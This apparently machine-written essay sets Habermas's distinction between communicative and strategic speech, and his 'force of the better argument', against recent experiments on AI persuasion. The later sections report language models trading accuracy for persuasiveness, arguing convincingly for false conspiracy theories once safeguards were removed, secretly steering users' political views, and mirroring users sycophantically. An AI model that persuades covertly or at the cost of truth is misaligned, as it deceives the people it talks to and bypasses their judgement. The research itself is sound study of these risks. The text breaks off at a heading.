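# Habermas's "unforced force of the better argument" when one speaker reasons far better than the other

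## Speech that seeks understanding and speech that seeks success

Jürgen Habermas was a German philosopher and sociologist who spent much of his career on the difference between convincing people and merely getting them to do something. He was born in Düsseldorf in 1929 and died in Starnberg, near Munich, on 14 March 2026 (Suhrkamp, *On the Passing of Jürgen Habermas*, 2026). "The unforced force of the better argument" was his phrase for the only pressure that ought to settle a dispute, and he tied the legitimacy of laws to agreement people could reach under that pressure alone.

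As a teenager, Habermas helped man defences on the western front in the last months of the war. Soon afterwards, broadcasts of the Nuremberg trials persuaded him that he had grown up under a criminal regime. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* also records his suggestion that childhood trouble speaking fluently may partly explain his interest in communication.

Habermas published his main work, *The Theory of Communicative Action*, in two volumes in 1981. He wrote it against a view of reason that he found in the sociologist Max Weber's account of action and, in a darker form, in the work of his own mentors, Max Horkheimer and Theodor Adorno. On this view, acting rationally is choosing efficient means to one's ends, so a more rational society is simply a better controlled one. Habermas thought this view mistook one use of reason for all of it. He looked for the rest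 in ordinary conversation, where people constantly ask each other for reasons, and hoped to find there a standard for criticising society that its members already rely on whenever they talk.

### What people do by talking

The argument begins with speech-act theory, the study of what people do in saying things, founded by the British philosopher J. L. Austin. Austin separated three acts within a single utterance. The first is simply saying something with a certain content. The second, the illocutionary act, is what the speaker does in saying it, such as promising, warning, requesting or confessing. The speaker can usually add "hereby" when naming this act, as in "I hereby promise you". The third, the perlocutionary act, is what the speaker brings about in the hearer by saying it.

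Habermas (1998) gives an example in *On the Pragmatics of Communication*, a collection that reprints the key chapter of the 1981 book. A woman tells a friend that she has given notice at her firm. Her illocutionary aim is to have the statement understood and accepted as an assertion, and she succeeds if her friend grasps it and believes it. If the news also frightens him, his fright is a perlocutionary effect. Her sentence alone doesn't determine whether that effect occurs, since a different friend might have felt relief.

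If the friend warns her against quitting, and she accepts the warning and stays, Habermas does not count her staying as a perlocutionary effect, because she is keeping a commitment she made by saying yes. If the friend had instead scared her into staying with a remark designed for that purpose, her staying would be an effect he produced. Her outward behaviour is the same in both cases, so an observer who sees only what she did afterwards cannot tell which one occurred.

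Habermas took another distinction between illocutionary and perlocutionary aims from the philosopher P. F. Strawson. A speaker can achieve an illocutionary aim only by expressing it. Nobody can promise in secret, for example. Perlocutionary aims tend to need hiding. A host who starts a long story late in the evening to keep a guest from leaving needs to hide that purpose, as does a commander who orders an attack so that his own troops will run into a trap. In 1981 Habermas made this tendency a rule, claiming that a speaker "may not let her perlocutionary aims be known" if she wants to succeed. The rule is too sweeping, because a friend can announce that she is telling a joke to cheer someone up, and the joke may still work.

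### Three ways to refuse a glass of water

For Habermas, hearers have reason to accept what a speaker says because the speaker vouches for it. A person who speaks to reach an understanding implicitly raises three validity claims: that what she says or takes for granted is true, that it is right for her to say it here and to this hearer, and that she is sincere.

Habermas gives the example of a professor who asks a seminar participant to bring her a glass of water. The student can object that he is not her employee, which contests the rightness of the request. He can say that she only wants to make him look bad in front of the others, which contests her sincerity. Or he can say that the nearest tap is too far away for him to get back before the session ends, which contests the truth of something her request presupposes. All three objections make immediate sense, even though a request does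 not state a fact.

Each of these refusals calls for an answer. Refusing is part of the hearer's yes-or-no position, the freedom to accept or reject a validity claim based on the reasons for it. A speaker who raises such a claim offers what Habermas calls a warranty, a promise to give convincing reasons if the hearer asks for them. In his account, this warranty usually leads people to accept what they hear without asking for reasons, because they assume the speaker would provide them.

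Sincerity differs from the other two claims because a speaker cannot establish it by argument. She can argue for the truth of a statement or the rightness of a request, but she can show that she means what she says only by acting consistently with it, so the hearer has to watch what she does.

There may not be exactly three claims. In the early 1970s Habermas counted a fourth, intelligibility, as the translator's introduction to Habermas (2001) explains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* reports the complaint that a hearer may also reject an utterance for its volume or style, and concludes that the case for exactly three begs the question. The philosopher Joseph Heath has argued that perhaps only the claim to truth belongs to the meaning of what people say, because one can understand a request without knowing what would justify it. The idea that a hearer may say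 no, and that the speaker then owes an answer, does not depend on the number of claims.

### Two kinds of action

In communicative action, speakers coordinate by reaching an understanding that each can accept or reject for reasons. In strategic action, a speaker openly or covertly treats the hearer's response as an effect to produce for the speaker's own ends.

People who act communicatively still pursue goals, but only on the condition that they can coordinate their plans on the basis of a shared view of the situation. Habermas treats strategic and communicative action as different attitudes, not as two ways of looking at the same conversation. He thinks the people involved can normally tell from their own perspective whether they are trying to influence someone or to come to an understanding with them. An agreement reached through understanding has to rest on convictions that both parties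 hold. If one party plainly extracts the other's assent by force, an onlooker may record an agreement, but the result "cannot subjectively count as agreement".

Habermas tends to describe the strategic actor as an egoist who calculates his own advantage. Several critics, including Heath, have objected that people can act strategically without being selfish, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the egoism as incidental to the distinction. That seems right, since a daughter who tricks her father into seeing a doctor acts strategically even if she does it entirely for his good. The "own ends" in the definition are whatever ends the speaker has set, including kind ones.

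Habermas defined communicative action more than once. In 1981 he reserved the term for exchanges in which every speaker has "illocutionary aims, and only illocutionary aims". Read literally, this excludes almost all speech, because people rarely speak only to have their words understood and accepted. They usually want some further result. A doctor who tells a smoker what the scan found may well hope that the news will alarm the smoker, and alarm is a perlocutionary effect. Under the strict wording, the doctor is then not acting communicatively, which is absurd if the diagnosis is true and the doctor has told all of it.

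The philosopher Uwe Steinhoff pressed this objection, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy prefers a formulation that Habermas gave in 1986, in which participants act communicatively when they pursue illocutionary aims "without reservation". They may also pursue perlocutionary goals, but only through illocutionary goals already achieved. By this definition the doctor acts communicatively, because she wants the alarm to come from the patient's understanding and accepting the diagnosis, and she withholds nothing that would change the patient's mind about it. A doctor who exaggerates the findings to cause the same alarm does not act communicatively, whatever her motives.

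The change is smaller than it looks. "Unreservedly" already appears in the 1981 text, a few lines from "only". Later in the same chapter, Habermas allows that speakers sometimes have to hint at what they cannot yet say directly. He counts such moments as communicative if the whole stretch of conversation rests on the participants' shared aim of understanding. He also allows that one utterance can be communicative towards the person it addresses and strategic towards someone else. A minister might answer a colleague's question honestly but time the answer to unsettle a rival who is listening.

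### Threats, lies and self-deception

Some strategic speech is candid, so lack of candour cannot be all that makes speech strategic. Habermas compares two ways of telling a man to put out his cigarette. In the first, the speaker demands it and has some means of penalising him if he refuses. She says openly what she wants and that she expects to get it. But she has raised a claim to power, and his reasons for giving in come from the penalty rather than from anything she has said. If he refuses, he is opposing her will without criticising what she said.

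In the second version, a flight attendant tells a passenger to stop smoking before landing and appeals to the safety regulations. If the passenger objects, the attendant will cite the regulations before mentioning any fine. The passenger can dispute whether the rule applies or is fair. Habermas therefore tightened his account to require that communicative action use speech acts with validity claims that a hearer can criticise, which a bare demand lacks.

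Demands backed by threats are open strategic action. So is hard bargaining, insofar as one side moves the other by what it offers or withholds. Habermas treats both rewards and penalties as ways of influencing a hearer's motives "in a merely empirical way".

Concealed strategic action takes two forms, which differ in who is deceived. In *Informal Logic*, Alan Gross quotes Habermas's 1982 formulation of the distinction. In manipulation, at least one participant deceives the others into thinking he is meeting the conditions of communicative action, which he has apparently accepted. The host with the long story is a mild case. In systematically distorted communication, at least one participant deceives himself, believing that he is trying to reach an understanding when he is acting strategically.

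In a 1974 essay, Habermas drew much of his evidence for the second form from families. One spouse, for example, deceives herself about her feelings for the other. Relatives who cannot risk an open quarrel interrupt each other, break off, or restate a disagreement as if it were an agreement, and so keep up what he calls a pseudo-consensus. Nobody is lying in the ordinary sense. The translator's introduction to Habermas presents these cases as communicative action that continues although its conditions have failed, and expressly not as a retreat into strategy, but the 1981 book classifies them as concealed strategic action. The classification varies because the cases are awkward for the theory. Even if participants can usually tell from the inside which attitude they have taken, these people cannot, and if asked in earnest what they are doing, they will give a sincere but wrong answer.

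### Discourse

In everyday communicative action, people trust that there are reasons behind what is said. When a hearer rejects a claim and a quick reply does not satisfy him, the participants can turn to strategic means, break off, or begin to argue properly, as Maeve Cooke explains in the introduction to Habermas. Habermas reserves the word "discourse" for the last of these, in which people pause what they were doing and test the disputed validity claim by reasons alone. The professor and the student would set aside the request for water and discuss whether professors may ask students for such favours at all.

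Argument of this sort has rules, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts into three levels. The lowest are rules of logic and consistent usage. Above them come rules of procedure. Participants assert only what they believe, and they justify an assertion on request or else give a reason for declining. The third level protects the discussion from coercion and inequality, and for this Habermas borrowed a set of rules from the legal philosopher Robert Alexy:

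1. Everyone who is competent to speak and act may take part.
2. Everyone may question any assertion, introduce any assertion, and express attitudes, desires and needs.
3. No coercion, internal or external, may keep a speaker from exercising these rights.

Habermas offered these rules as a sample and never published a complete list. The rules permit people to do certain things, but whether they also require that people be equally able to do them is a separate question.

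To establish the authority of the rules, Habermas asks whether a person could deny one of them in the course of an argument without undercutting what she is doing. His model is a sentence of G. E. Moore's: "It is raining but I don't believe it." Both halves could be true together, so the content is not contradictory. But asserting that it is raining implies that the speaker believes it, and the second half denies this. Habermas calls this a performative contradiction. Someone who uses reasons to try to convince her audience that reasons should not count is in a similar position.

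His colleague Karl-Otto Apel thought that this test could give a minimal ethics its ultimate justification. Habermas came to claim only that it identifies the rules that arguers already rely on. It does not prove that any particular moral norm holds. Nor does it prove that anyone ought to argue, because a tyrant who gives orders and never argues does not contradict himself.

### An ideal that people presuppose

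Habermas knew that no actual discussion fully satisfies the rules. People routinely assume they can distinguish a consensus that rests on reasons from one that merely happens to exist, and in lectures at Princeton in 1971 he asked how they do it. To model what they assume, he described an ideal speech situation in which only reasons determine the outcome, all participants are equally entitled to assert, question, object and justify, and all express their true intentions.

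Habermas meant this as something people presuppose when they argue, though readers have often taken it for a description of how people talk, or a blueprint for organising a meeting, and have objected that it is hopelessly idealised. A juror who argues in earnest with the other eleven behaves as though nobody in the room has taken a bribe or is withholding relevant evidence, though she may never have put the thought into words and it may be false. If she learns the next day that one juror took a bribe, the verdict looks different to her, which it would not if she had been indifferent on the point all along. She now judges the deliberation defective by the standard she had presupposed, even though the jury did not meet it.

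Cooke's introduction to Habermas describes such suppositions as unavoidable and as "typically counterfactual". They are unavoidable because making them is part of what it means to take part in an argument. People do breach them, but others then have grounds for complaint. People satisfy the suppositions approximately at best, and the model does not specify how large a shortfall spoils the result, though a bribe would and a small imbalance in eloquence presumably would not.

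### Whether strategic speech is parasitic

Habermas also held that reaching understanding is "the inherent telos of human language", its built-in purpose, and that strategic uses of language are parasitic on communicative ones. A concealed strategic speaker must achieve the illocutionary aim before the hidden one can succeed. The commander who wants his troops in the trap needs them to take his order as an order, and the host needs the guest to take the story as a story. Honest speakers don't depend on deceivers in this way, so Habermas concluded that the use of language to reach understanding is the original use.

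Most commentators think this argument fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy names Michael Baurmann, Steinhoff and Adrian Blau among them and gives two reasons. First, Habermas adjusted Austin's terms so that illocutionary aims go with communicative action and perlocutionary aims with strategic action, which more or less put the conclusion in the premises. Second, it is unclear how much "reaching understanding" covers. Habermas later separated a weak form of communicative action, in which speakers claim only that what they say is true, from a strong form, in which they also bind each other through shared norms. A swindler needs his victim to understand and believe him but has no use for a shared norm, so his dependence on ordinary speech cannot show that the strong form is basic.

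Open threats pose a further difficulty for Habermas's claim that strategic speech is parasitic on speech that seeks understanding. By his own analysis, a person understands a bare demand once he knows what would satisfy it and what will happen if he refuses. The speaker isn't pretending or relying on anyone's trust, so open threats don't seem to depend on speech that seeks understanding.

Steinhoff goes further and reverses the thesis. He defends the traditional theory of action, which treats choosing means to ends as the basic form of rationality, and argues that communicative rationality reduces to this means-end reasoning. On this view, speaking to be understood is another way of pursuing an aim.

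Heath accepts that Habermas's own argument is not conclusive. He argues instead that instrumental and strategic action cannot account for the use of language in the first place, without relying on the claim that liars need honest speech. If he is right, a person who uses words strategically relies on a practice that strategic calculation could not have produced. In his 1971 lectures, Habermas makes a similar argument, which he took from Ludwig Wittgenstein. As summarized in the translator's introduction to Habermas, the argument is that a word has a stable meaning only if its users follow a rule, and a person follows a rule only if someone else could check whether she has it right. Creatures that only observed and predicted one another's noises would therefore have no language.

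This is the more promising argument, but its conclusion is more modest. It makes strategic speech depend on shared meanings and mutual correction. It does not establish that people aim at agreement simply by speaking, let alone at agreement on how to act.

The distinction can survive even if the parasitism claim fails. Blau and Heath both regard the distinction as useful and think other arguments can support it. We can still ask of any utterance whether the speaker relies on an aim she must hide, and whether she has given the hearer anything he could reasonably say no to. But without the parasitism claim, we lose the ranking of one kind of speech above the other, and with it the hope of condemning manipulation merely by pointing to what language is for. That hope was already doubtful, because explaining the function of a practice does not justify it, as Herbert Schnädelbach objected early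 on. Anyone who thinks manipulation is wrong will need a moral reason for saying so.

Habermas's examples involve people who can follow one another with some effort, such as a professor and a student or a flight attendant and a passenger. Suppose instead that one speaker, perhaps an AI system, reasons so much better than its hearer that the hearer could not find, test or even follow the arguments that matter. Suppose also that the speaker can foresee what each available explanation will lead the hearer to believe. If the speaker explains itself in good faith, can the two still reach an understanding that the hearer accepts for reasons? Or does everything the speaker says become strategic action, whatever it intends?

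## The better argument and the more persuasive one

Habermas's German phrase, *der zwanglose Zwang des besseren Arguments*, literally means "the compulsion-free compulsion of the better argument". He used it, with small variations, for decades. In *Legitimation Crisis* (1976), he described discourse as communication whose structure assures participants that "no force except that of the better argument is exercised" and that every motive is excluded except the cooperative search for truth. In *Moral Consciousness and Communicative Action* (1983), he wrote that people cannot argue without supposing, among other things, that no other force is at work. In *Between Facts and Norms* (1992), he applied the phrase to politics. He adapted a list of conditions for democratic deliberation from the American philosopher Joshua Cohen, and required that participants say yes or no to a proposal only because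 of the unforced force of the better argument.

None of these passages defines "better". The word can mean several things, and when one side argues much more skilfully than the other, an argument can be better in one sense but not in another.

### How a reason can move someone without coercing her

The passage in *Legitimation Crisis* is part of a dispute with the philosopher Karl-Heinz Ilting, who had explained norms as contracts. On his account, two people who want something from each other strike a bargain, and the bargain binds them. Habermas replied that if the bargain rests only on inclination, interest and fear of sanctions, nobody can explain why a party should still feel bound once those motives change. He argued that to make sense of "ought", we need motives that people can support with reasons. Otherwise one motive is as good as another, and each is "justified by its mere existence".

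Reasons exert a kind of force. A woman who reads a cancellation notice at the station cannot just decide to go on believing that her train will come. Nobody has coerced her, because the notice changes her belief only through her own judgement of what it shows. If she then notices that it has yesterday's date on it, she stops believing that the train is cancelled. A man who threatened her with a stick to get her onto the bus would give her a reason to obey, but no reason to think that the bus was the right way to travel.

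Habermas followed the philosophers Charles Sanders Peirce and Stephen Toulmin in looking for the force of argument outside strict deduction. A valid deduction only brings out what its premises already contain. The arguments Habermas calls substantial, such as explanations and justifications, go beyond their premises and can convince people without being conclusive. Both sides can then have good reasons, and people have to compare them.

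### What "better" can mean

Suppose the residents of a block of flats must decide whether to replace their boiler or patch it. Ines, a heating engineer who hates speaking in public, says the heat exchanger has cracked and will fail in the winter. Paul, a barrister, wants to save the money. He makes eleven points, among them the manufacturer's figures on average lifespan, the cost of credit, and a neighbouring block where patching the boiler caused no trouble. Ines knows most of these have no bearing on a cracked exchanger, but by the time she has found the words to answer the first, Paul has reached the fifth. The residents are sincerely convinced and vote to patch the boiler, which fails in January.

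Ines had the better argument if "better" means sound, with true premises that support the conclusion. Paul had it if "better" means harder to rebut, at least in that room, since nobody there managed to answer him. He also had it if "better" means accepted by these hearers. "Better" can also mean acceptable under ideal conditions. If the residents had unlimited time, Ines were at ease and everyone were free to question each point, they would presumably have sided with her.

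In a second version of the case, Ines mistook a stain for a crack, the boiler would have run for another ten years, and Paul was right. The meeting goes exactly as before and ends in the same vote, so the residents have no way of telling which version they are in.

An argument that survives criticism ordinarily deserves some trust, but how much depends on how well the critics can spot flaws. Suppose that sound arguments always survive, that critics catch a flawed one with probability *d*, and that an argument is as likely to be sound as flawed before anyone speaks. The probability that a surviving argument is sound is then 1/(2 − *d*). If critics catch nine flawed arguments in ten, this is about 91%, but if they catch only one in ten, it is about 53%, barely above the initial 50%. A skilled speaker who faces weak critics will usually win whether the argument is sound or flawed, so winning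 gives the audience very little evidence that it is sound.

Habermas could not use "accepted by these hearers" as his standard, because every successful speech would then contain the better argument. His standard had to come from the conditions of the discussion, as it does in the ideal speech situation. G. Thomas Goodnight explains in *Predicaments of Communication, Argument, and Power* (2003) that Habermas looks at arguing in three ways. As a product, an argument should give grounds for its claim. As a procedure, arguing should end a dispute through agreement brought about by reasons. As a process, it aims to convince a "universal audience", the philosophers Chaïm Perelman and Lucie Olbrechts-Tyteca's term for all reasonable people, not only those present. Goodnight also quotes Habermas's remark that what is valid "must be able to prove its worth against any future objections". Paul's argument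 fails that test as soon as a competent engineer hears it.

Even under ideal conditions, people may not accept the sound argument. If only Ines ever saw the crack, and she has lost the photograph, a perfectly fair discussion might reject her claim although it is true. In the early 1970s Habermas explained truth as what people would agree on under ideal conditions. By the late 1990s he had given this up for factual claims, arguing that even an ideally justified statement may be false, but he kept a version of it for moral rightness. For a factual question such as the one about the boiler, then, ideal discussion can help people identify the sound argument but does not guarantee that they will.

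### Whether a good argument is itself a form of power

Some philosophers deny that the contrast between reasons and force goes very deep. Michel Foucault, the French historian and philosopher, held that power not only forbids things but also produces habits, kinds of expertise and standards for what counts as knowledge. On this view, Paul's success began long before the meeting, with the schooling and years in court that taught him to sound reasonable and taught others to hear him that way. In a 1984 interview, Foucault called it utopian to imagine communication in which truths circulate freely without any coercive effects.

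The American philosopher Amy Allen, who used Habermas's phrase as the title of a 2012 paper on reason and power in his political theory, makes a related point about upbringing. People have to learn to respond to reasons alone, and they learn it as children, from adults they depend on who reward and punish them. If so, the capacity that is supposed to be independent of power develops partly through it.

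Rainer Forst, who studied under Habermas, defines power in his 2015 paper *Noumenal Power* as the capacity to get others to think or do what they otherwise would not have, and he locates it in the reasons they come to accept. ("Noumenal" is Kant's term for what belongs to thought.) A kidnapper has no power over a family that does not take his threat seriously, though he may still do harm. Threats, lies and good arguments all count as exercises of power on this definition, so power is neither good nor bad in itself. Forst judges it morally by whether the justification would hold up among people who owe each other reasons as equals.

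In lectures published in 1985, Habermas replied to Foucault that a critic who treats all persuasion as power can no longer say what is wrong with domination. Such a critic would also have trouble saying why readers should accept his analysis because of his evidence, as he evidently wants them to. Habermas's reply to Ilting was similar, since it held that if all motives have equal standing, nobody can criticise any of them. The reply to Foucault works against the claim that convincing and coercing are the same, but not against the milder claim that the two are usually mixed.

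A Habermasian can answer the point about upbringing by saying that how someone acquired an ability does not determine how they use it. A child who learned arithmetic from a harsh teacher can still catch the teacher's mistakes. This reply is convincing for arithmetic but less so for judgements about whose complaint deserves an answer, because a girl whose family has taught her that her objections are whining may never raise the one that would have mattered.

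One can accept Forst's definition, call good arguments a form of power, and still ask whether a hearer could have examined the reasons and said no. Foucault came close to this position in the same interview. He saw nothing wrong with someone who knows more teaching those who know less, and thought the danger lay in arbitrary authority over the pupil. Forst's account brings out a harder problem. If power lies in supplying reasons that others will accept, then a speaker who can supply acceptable-looking reasons for almost anything has a great deal of power and never needs to threaten anyone.

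### AI systems against debaters and canvassers

Experiments on AI persuasion give some idea of what a speaker who reasons far better than its hearers can do. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, draws an everyday version of Habermas's distinction: persuasion gives people reasons that they can inspect and reject, whereas manipulation bypasses that process by deceiving them. Most of the experiments look like persuasion in this sense, because the AI system does little but offer facts and arguments, though the hearers may not be able to inspect them.

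*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of AI persuasion against human experts. It covers four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 hearers. In the first three, each hearer rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes with an AI system or a human, and then rated it again. Nobody told the hearers which kind of partner they had. A comparison group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

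The human persuaders were chosen for their skill or experience. The team ran a four-round tournament among 1,154 ordinary people and invited roughly the best tenth. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The 19 professional canvassers had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their work.

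| Human persuaders | Shift they produced (percentage points) | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Among hearers who initially opposed the proposal, 48% ended up supporting it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of humans. Forty-three debaters returned for two four-hour coaching sessions, in which they could practise against the AI system that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They improved by only one point, which could easily have been chance.

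When the researchers held the AI system to roughly the coached debaters' speed and message length, it lost its lead and did exactly as well as they did. Normally it answered in under a second with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. The slower version also made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across thirteen groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of such claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasive effect. The average number of accurate claims accounted for 75%.

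This is a measurement of Paul's advantage over Ines. The AI system won by making more points in the time than a champion debater could, not by making each point better. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues list three possible explanations and say that their data cannot separate them. Each extra claim may add a little weight. A longer list may be more likely to include the one consideration that matters to a particular hearer. Or people may take the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong. In the first two, reasons move the hearer, since a case with thirty relevant facts behind it can really be better than a case with ten. In the third, the hearer responds to an impression of the argument without weighing its content.

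Hearers were also poor at telling true claims from false ones. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with the hearer's sense that the partner had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated with the feeling of having learned a lot as accurate ones were. The hearers were relying on the speaker's warranty that the claims had good grounds, and they could not find out in 15 minutes which ones did.

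In the fourth experiment, each hearer could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI system or to canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity. The canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person over the comparison group, and the AI system increased them by 21.3 pence. It was instructed to explain concretely what a donation would achieve, so here too it worked mainly by giving information.

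Most of these effects faded. When the team contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI systems' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The humans' effect had shrunk from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

### More claims, less accuracy

An earlier set of experiments explains why the AI systems in the debating contest were told to argue with facts. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025, later published in *Science*), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 language models argue about 707 political issues with 76,977 people in Britain. They randomly assigned the models one of eight strategies, including telling stories, appealing to the hearer's moral values, and supplying facts and evidence. Supplying facts and evidence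 worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the models were told only to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average.

The methods that critics of AI persuasion have feared most, such as psychological targeting, had little effect, while evidence had a large one. This looks encouraging for anyone who hopes that reasons move people. Of the 466,769 claims the researchers checked, however, 81% came out as more accurate than not, and accuracy fell where persuasion rose. When told to use facts, one version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time, compared with 78% under the other strategies. The researchers also trained a separate model to predict which of several draft replies would persuade most, and used it to choose each reply. In the openly available models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points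 and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods would have an effect of 15.9 points, with about 30% of claims inaccurate.

False claims do not seem to explain why the models were persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up its information, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. The number of false claims made no difference once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. More likely, pressure to produce more evidence led the models to supply more than they could get right, and hearers gave true and false claims equal credence.

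In the study's data, training mattered more to persuasion than model size did. Among models with the same conversational training, a tenfold increase in computing power went with 1.8 points more persuasion, while two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in how their developer had trained them after the initial stage were 3.5 points apart. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found in two survey experiments with 19,145 people that recent models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

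### Arguing people out of conspiracy theories, and into them

Most policy questions have no agreed answer for checking who had the better argument. Conspiracy theories are more useful for this because most of the popular ones are false.

The research began with a hopeful result. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. The language model GPT-4 Turbo then replied to that evidence over three rounds lasting about eight minutes in total. People knew they were talking to an AI system. Belief fell by around 20% on average, and in the first of the two main experiments the fall had not faded two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading. Belief did not drop significantly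 among the few participants who had named conspiracies that really happened, such as the CIA's MK Ultra programme. This is what one would hope to see if people were responding to the truth, but with so few participants the estimate is extremely uncertain.

Follow-up experiments removed possible explanations one at a time. *Just the Facts* (2026) reports that the effect was not detectably weaker when participants were told that the AI system would try to persuade them, or when the system supplied relevant facts and counterarguments without any stated aim of persuading. The latter still lowered belief by 11.6 points on a 100-point scale. An earlier version of the paper, covering 1,297 people and eight variations, found that the effect disappeared in one case, when the AI system tried to persuade people without presenting any counterevidence.

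Another result is hard to reconcile with that of the debating contest. Halving the length of the conversation and cutting the number of claims from 26 to 18 also made no detectable difference, so the number of claims is evidently not all that matters. Perhaps 18 claims are plenty, or perhaps a reply aimed at a person's own evidence does not need to be long or make many claims to succeed.

So the counterevidence was necessary, but this doesn't show that it had to be true. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether it did. They asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had an AI system argue for or against it. In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o whose safeguards the researchers had removed, belief rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the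 theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. The sizes of the two effects did not differ significantly, even though a check of the theories rated 91% of them false. Participants who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the arguments as stronger and reported learning more new information than those who heard the case against it.

If "better" means sound, a case for a false theory and a case against it cannot both be the better argument, yet both won about equally often. We therefore cannot tell which argument was better from a hearer's change of mind. We cannot tell from the hearer's own impression either, since in this experiment it favoured the wrong side.

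The researchers then told the ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The case against conspiracies kept its strength, at 11.0 points, while the case for them dropped to 4.6. Part of the drop came from conversations in which the model started to lay out accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. But even when it kept to its assigned side, it was only about two-thirds as persuasive as before. So when both sides must be honest about facts, the true conclusion gains an advantage it otherwise lacks. This fits Habermas's view that the force of the better argument depends on the conditions under which people argue. Still, the advantage is incomplete, because an AI system can select and arrange true statements to suggest something false.

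In a later experiment, three of four recent models argued for conspiracy theories when told to. The fourth, GPT-5.2, mostly argued against them instead, and participants' belief in them fell by 14 points.

In one respect, the deceived participants had responded to reasons. After the experiment, another instance of the AI system rebutted the false claims they had heard. In the first experiment, belief dropped by 19 points and ended below where it had started. Like the woman who notices yesterday's date on the cancellation notice, these people gave up the belief once they learned that its support was bad. The correction was itself a persuasive conversation with an AI system, so the test is imperfect, but it suggests that false evidence misled them, rather than some influence that bypassed their judgement.

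People who trusted AI more also shifted their views more in both directions, by about 5 points for each standard deviation of trust. Some apparent conviction may therefore be deference, which is accepting a claim because of who makes it, without grasping the reasons for it. Frequent users of AI were harder to persuade.

### Open and hidden persuasion

Habermas thought in 1981 that speakers who aim at an effect usually have to hide that aim. The warned participants in the conspiracy experiments already count against this, and so does the field experiment *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). The researchers gave 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. One group's chatbot secretly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Another group had an ordinary chatbot and then a single openly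 persuasive conversation. The hidden campaign shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations and the open conversation by 0.36, which correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no policy question.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of secrecy, because someone who rarely asks a chatbot about economics would have met few of the hidden arguments, whereas the open conversation was entirely about economics. It does show that a speaker can announce an aim to persuade and still be very persuasive. But being open about the aim does not make the exchange communicative action, because the researchers had chosen the side and the chatbot's task was to move the user towards it. A user can know all this and still not know which considerations the chatbot has left out.

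How much people use their freedom to say no also depends on whom they think they are talking to. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments on matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some participants believed they were chatting with a person and others with an AI system, but a language model wrote all the replies. Those who believed it was an AI system argued back less and changed their minds more. Many people in pilot studies thought that an AI system had no real opinion or a fixed one, so there seemed little point in trying to change it. A hearer who says yes because objecting seems futile has hardly used the yes-or-no position, even though nobody has taken it from him.

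The label does not always matter. ScienceUpFirst's *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* summarises an experiment with nearly 1,000 people in which AI-written arguments lowered belief in conspiracies and other inaccurate claims, whether participants thought the arguments came from a human or a machine. The topics may explain the difference. Whether a document is genuine is a question of fact, so the evidence may matter more, and the partner's open-mindedness less, than in a chat about when to exercise.

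Esra Dönmez and Agnieszka Falenska applied Habermas's categories directly in *"I understand your perspective"* (2025). They had three language models write counterarguments for discussions from ChangeMyView, an online forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. They compared these with human replies that had changed the poster's mind, looking for signs of what they call illocutionary intent, such as conveying knowledge, building trust or signalling similarity. The models' texts often showed these signs more strongly than the human replies. They also tended to mirror the poster's way of communicating, which the researchers associate with changes of opinion and describe as sycophantic. Crowd workers preferred the models' arguments.

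The finding matters for anyone who hopes to recognise communicative action by how it sounds. Building trust is not strictly an illocutionary aim, because a speaker does not achieve it just by having her words understood and accepted as what they are. And a text can show every sign of concern for the reader's view without any behind it. Habermas said that speakers establish sincerity by how they act over time, which a single well-judged reply cannot show.

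Outside paid studies, people can also choose not to listen. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the large effects in experiments have not turned into visible persuasion outside them. Velez and colleagues think survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies because a chatbot cannot make anyone sit through an openly persuasive conversation. This limits a persuasive speaker's reach, but less so when people seek out the speaker's advice, as they would with a system they had found to be usually right.

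### How large a gap the experiments tested

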